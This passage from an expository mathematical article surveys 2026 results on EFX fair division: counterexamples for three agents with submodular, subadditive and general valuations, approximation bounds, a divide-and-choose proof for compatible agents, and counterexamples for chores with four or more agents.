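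The counterexample consisted of three rankings of all 256 bundles, which made it impractical to check by hand. In May 2026, *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave more symmetric examples that people can check. The two teams' later joint paper, *EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026), gave an even simpler counterexample.

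The joint paper's example has two goods each of types A, B, and C, and two single goods, $x$ and $y$. Agent 1's value for a bundle is the highest value this table lists for any set contained in the bundle.

| Set | Value to agent 1 |
|---|---|
| B, C and $x$ | 7 |
| A and $y$ | 6 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A and $x$ | 4 |
| B and $y$, or C and $y$ | 3 |
| A and B, or A and C | 2 |
| Any other good or pair | 1 |

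Agent 2 has the same valuation with A and B swapped, and agent 3 has it with A and C swapped. Each agent therefore most wants to combine $y$ with a different type.

Suppose first that the top row of the table did not exist. Every agent would then need at least two goods. An agent with fewer would have a value of at most 1, while someone else would have at least four goods, and any four goods contain a pair worth more than 1 to everyone. The competition for the best pairs rules out all but one EFX allocation, apart from copies in which the agents and their types trade places:

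- Agent 1 gets A and $y$, worth 6 to her.
- Agent 2 gets B, both C goods and $x$, worth 4 to him.
- Agent 3 gets A and B, worth 5 to her.

The top row destroys this allocation. Removing one C from agent 2's bundle leaves B, C and $x$, which agent 1 values at 7.

The higher value could still make another allocation EFX by satisfying an agent who holds such a triple. Every agent's triple contains $x$, so only one of them can hold theirs. Suppose agent 1 has B, C and $x$. Without the C, her bundle would still be worth 4 to agent 2, so he needs either B and $y$ or A and C. Agent 3 similarly needs either C and $y$ or A and B. If agent 2 took the remaining B and $y$, agent 3 could form neither of her pairs. Agent 2 must therefore have A and C, and by the same reasoning agent 3 must have A and B. Only $y$ is left, and whichever bundle it joins would give someone else agent 2's favourite pair, B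 and $y$, or agent 3's, C and $y$. The agent who favours that pair would envy the bundle even after some other good was removed. None of the 6,561 possible allocations is therefore EFX.

The three agents differ only in which type they treat as their own. Three agents with identical valuations always have an EFX allocation, so even this small difference can rule one out.

### How close three agents can get

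The example also works for submodular valuations, because EFX depends only on how agents rank bundles. First add a tiny bonus for each good, so that extra goods always raise a bundle's rank, and then give a bundle at rank $k$ the value

$$1 - 2^{-k}.$$

Adding a good to a bundle now closes at least half of the gap between the bundle's value and 1. Once the bundle has grown, at most half of that gap is left, so the same good can't add more to the larger bundle than to the smaller one. The ranking of bundles is unchanged, but the valuation now has diminishing returns. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues refine this idea so that it works for an even narrower class, in which a bundle's value is the total weight of the features its goods cover.

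If exact EFX is impossible, we can relax it with a fraction $\alpha$ below 1. Whichever good we take out of someone else's bundle, an agent must then value what she has at no less than $\alpha$ times what remains there. For general monotone valuations, no $\alpha > 0$ can always be achieved. If we replace the values 1 to 7 by $L, L^2, \ldots, L^7$ for a large number $L$, then in every allocation some agent values her own bundle at most $1/L$ times as much as another agent's bundle after the removal of some good.

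Subadditive valuations don't allow such large differences. Mackenzie and Suzuki's limit comes from spacing the seven values evenly, in proportional terms, between ½ and 1. Any two non-empty bundles then have a combined value of at least 1, which makes the valuations subadditive. Each value is

$$2^{-1/6} \approx 0.891$$

times the next one. Since every allocation leaves someone at least one step below what she envies, no fraction above 0.891 is always possible.

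The table compares the best fractions that can always be achieved for two and three agents.

| Valuations | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | 1 | between 0.794 and 0.958 |
| Subadditive | 1 | between 0.794 and 0.891 |
| General monotone | 1 | 0 |

The lower figure of 0.794 comes from the joint paper, where only one agent has to accept the approximation. The other two get exact EFX, even if their valuations are not subadditive.

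Three agents can also get exact EFX by leaving out at most one good, as Ryoga Mahara had shown for all monotone valuations. With seven or fewer goods, they do not need to leave any out. The counterexample extends to any larger group of $n$ agents with at least $n+5$ goods.

### Divide and choose inside a group of three

The two-agent method remains useful for proving that EFX allocations exist for three agents. Alkassar and colleagues' paper of 30 November 2026 uses it to settle the case where two agents compete for the same bundle. A bundle is acceptable to an agent if receiving it would satisfy her in the EFX sense. During the search, one agent, the cutter, always has two bundles acceptable to her, a poorer one $P$ and a richer one $R$. At least one of the other two agents accepts the third bundle, $D$. If those two agents can take different acceptable bundles, the cutter takes the remaining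 one and the search ends. Otherwise, $D$ is the only bundle either of them accepts.

Sometimes moving a single good from $D$ to $P$ and then rearranging the goods is enough to make progress. When it isn't, each of the two competitors can split the combined goods of $P$ and $D$ into two bundles that are both worth more to them than $R$. They then use divide and choose on those goods, and $R$ is set aside for the cutter. If both get bundles they value more than $R$, neither envies her.

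If the cutter still prefers part of one competitor's new bundle to $R$, she keeps $R$ and the smallest such part as her two bundles, and the method continues. Both bundles are worth more to her than $P$ was, so her poorer bundle improves every time and the process must eventually end.

Ordinary divide and choose may not be enough for this step, because each competitor needs a bundle that is worth more than $R$ and also satisfies EFX towards the other. The agent who cuts can guarantee this, but the one who chooses may not get it. Alkassar and colleagues therefore use their lemma in which either agent may cut. It applies to compatible agents, meaning two agents who never both prefer each half of their own cut to either half of the other's. They prove that three agents always have an EFX allocation if two of them are compatible and the third has any monotone valuation.

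ChatGPT also found the central step of the paper's first proof, and Anthropic's model Claude checked it. The human researchers then found a second proof, described above, by inserting the two-agent step into the 2022 method.

So no two of the three agents in the counterexamples can be compatible. Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues had already shown that every counterexample for three agents has a closely related conflict between each pair. For some bundle $B$, each agent in the pair can split the remaining goods into two parts and prefer both to $B$, but prefers $B$ to either part of the other agent's split.

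### Four agents, and chores

For four or more agents with additive values, nobody knows whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists. Alkassar and colleagues list the main cases in which one does: four agents with at most nine goods, and any number of agents with at most three different valuations among them. Four agents can always get an EFX allocation if they can leave one good unallocated. Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* presents the search for a counterexample as an open challenge. A solution is a table of whole-number values small enough for a computer to check every allocation.

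In June, He and Tao (2026) proved in *EFX for Additive Chores* that an EFX allocation of chores need not exist for any number of agents from four upward. For chores, EFX requires that an agent's envy disappear whichever chore is removed from her own bundle. Their example for four agents has 13 chores, with the following costs.

| | Each of 3 large chores | Each of 5 B chores | Each of 5 C chores |
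|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 20 | 7 | 1 |

Each agent's costs add up to 100. Suppose agent 1 had two large chores. After dropping one chore, her cost would still be at least 20, so the other three bundles would have to cost her exactly 20 each. One would be the remaining large chore, and the other two would share five C chores, so one of those two bundles would cost her at least 21, which is a contradiction. By symmetry, no agent can have two large chores.

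Three agents therefore have one large chore each, and we can suppose agent 1 has none. Agent 1's bundle must cost every agent at least 20. If it cost another agent less, that agent would have to hold just one large chore, and the other two could have at most one small chore each. Agent 1 would then have at least eight small chores. Even after she dropped one, the rest would cost her at least 23, more than the 20 that the single large chore would cost her.

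Her bundle must contain at least three B chores and three C chores to cost every agent at least 20. It costs her at least 23 even without one of the B chores, so each of the other three bundles must also cost her at least 23. Each of those three would have to contain a C chore as well as its large chore, but at most two C chores are left.

Epoch AI considers this result some evidence that a counterexample for goods may exist. But He and Tao's example uses only two different cost functions, and a counterexample for goods would need more variety. An EFX allocation of goods always exists when the agents have at most three different additive valuations, so a counterexample would need at least four agents who all value the goods differently.

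Whether an EFX allocation of chores always exists for three agents with additive costs is still an open question, as Christoforidis (2026) notes in *A Note on EFX Inapproximability for Chores*. *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (2026) extends the known cases from six chores to eight. Christoforidis shows that when costs are submodular, an EFX allocation may not exist even for three agents and six chores.
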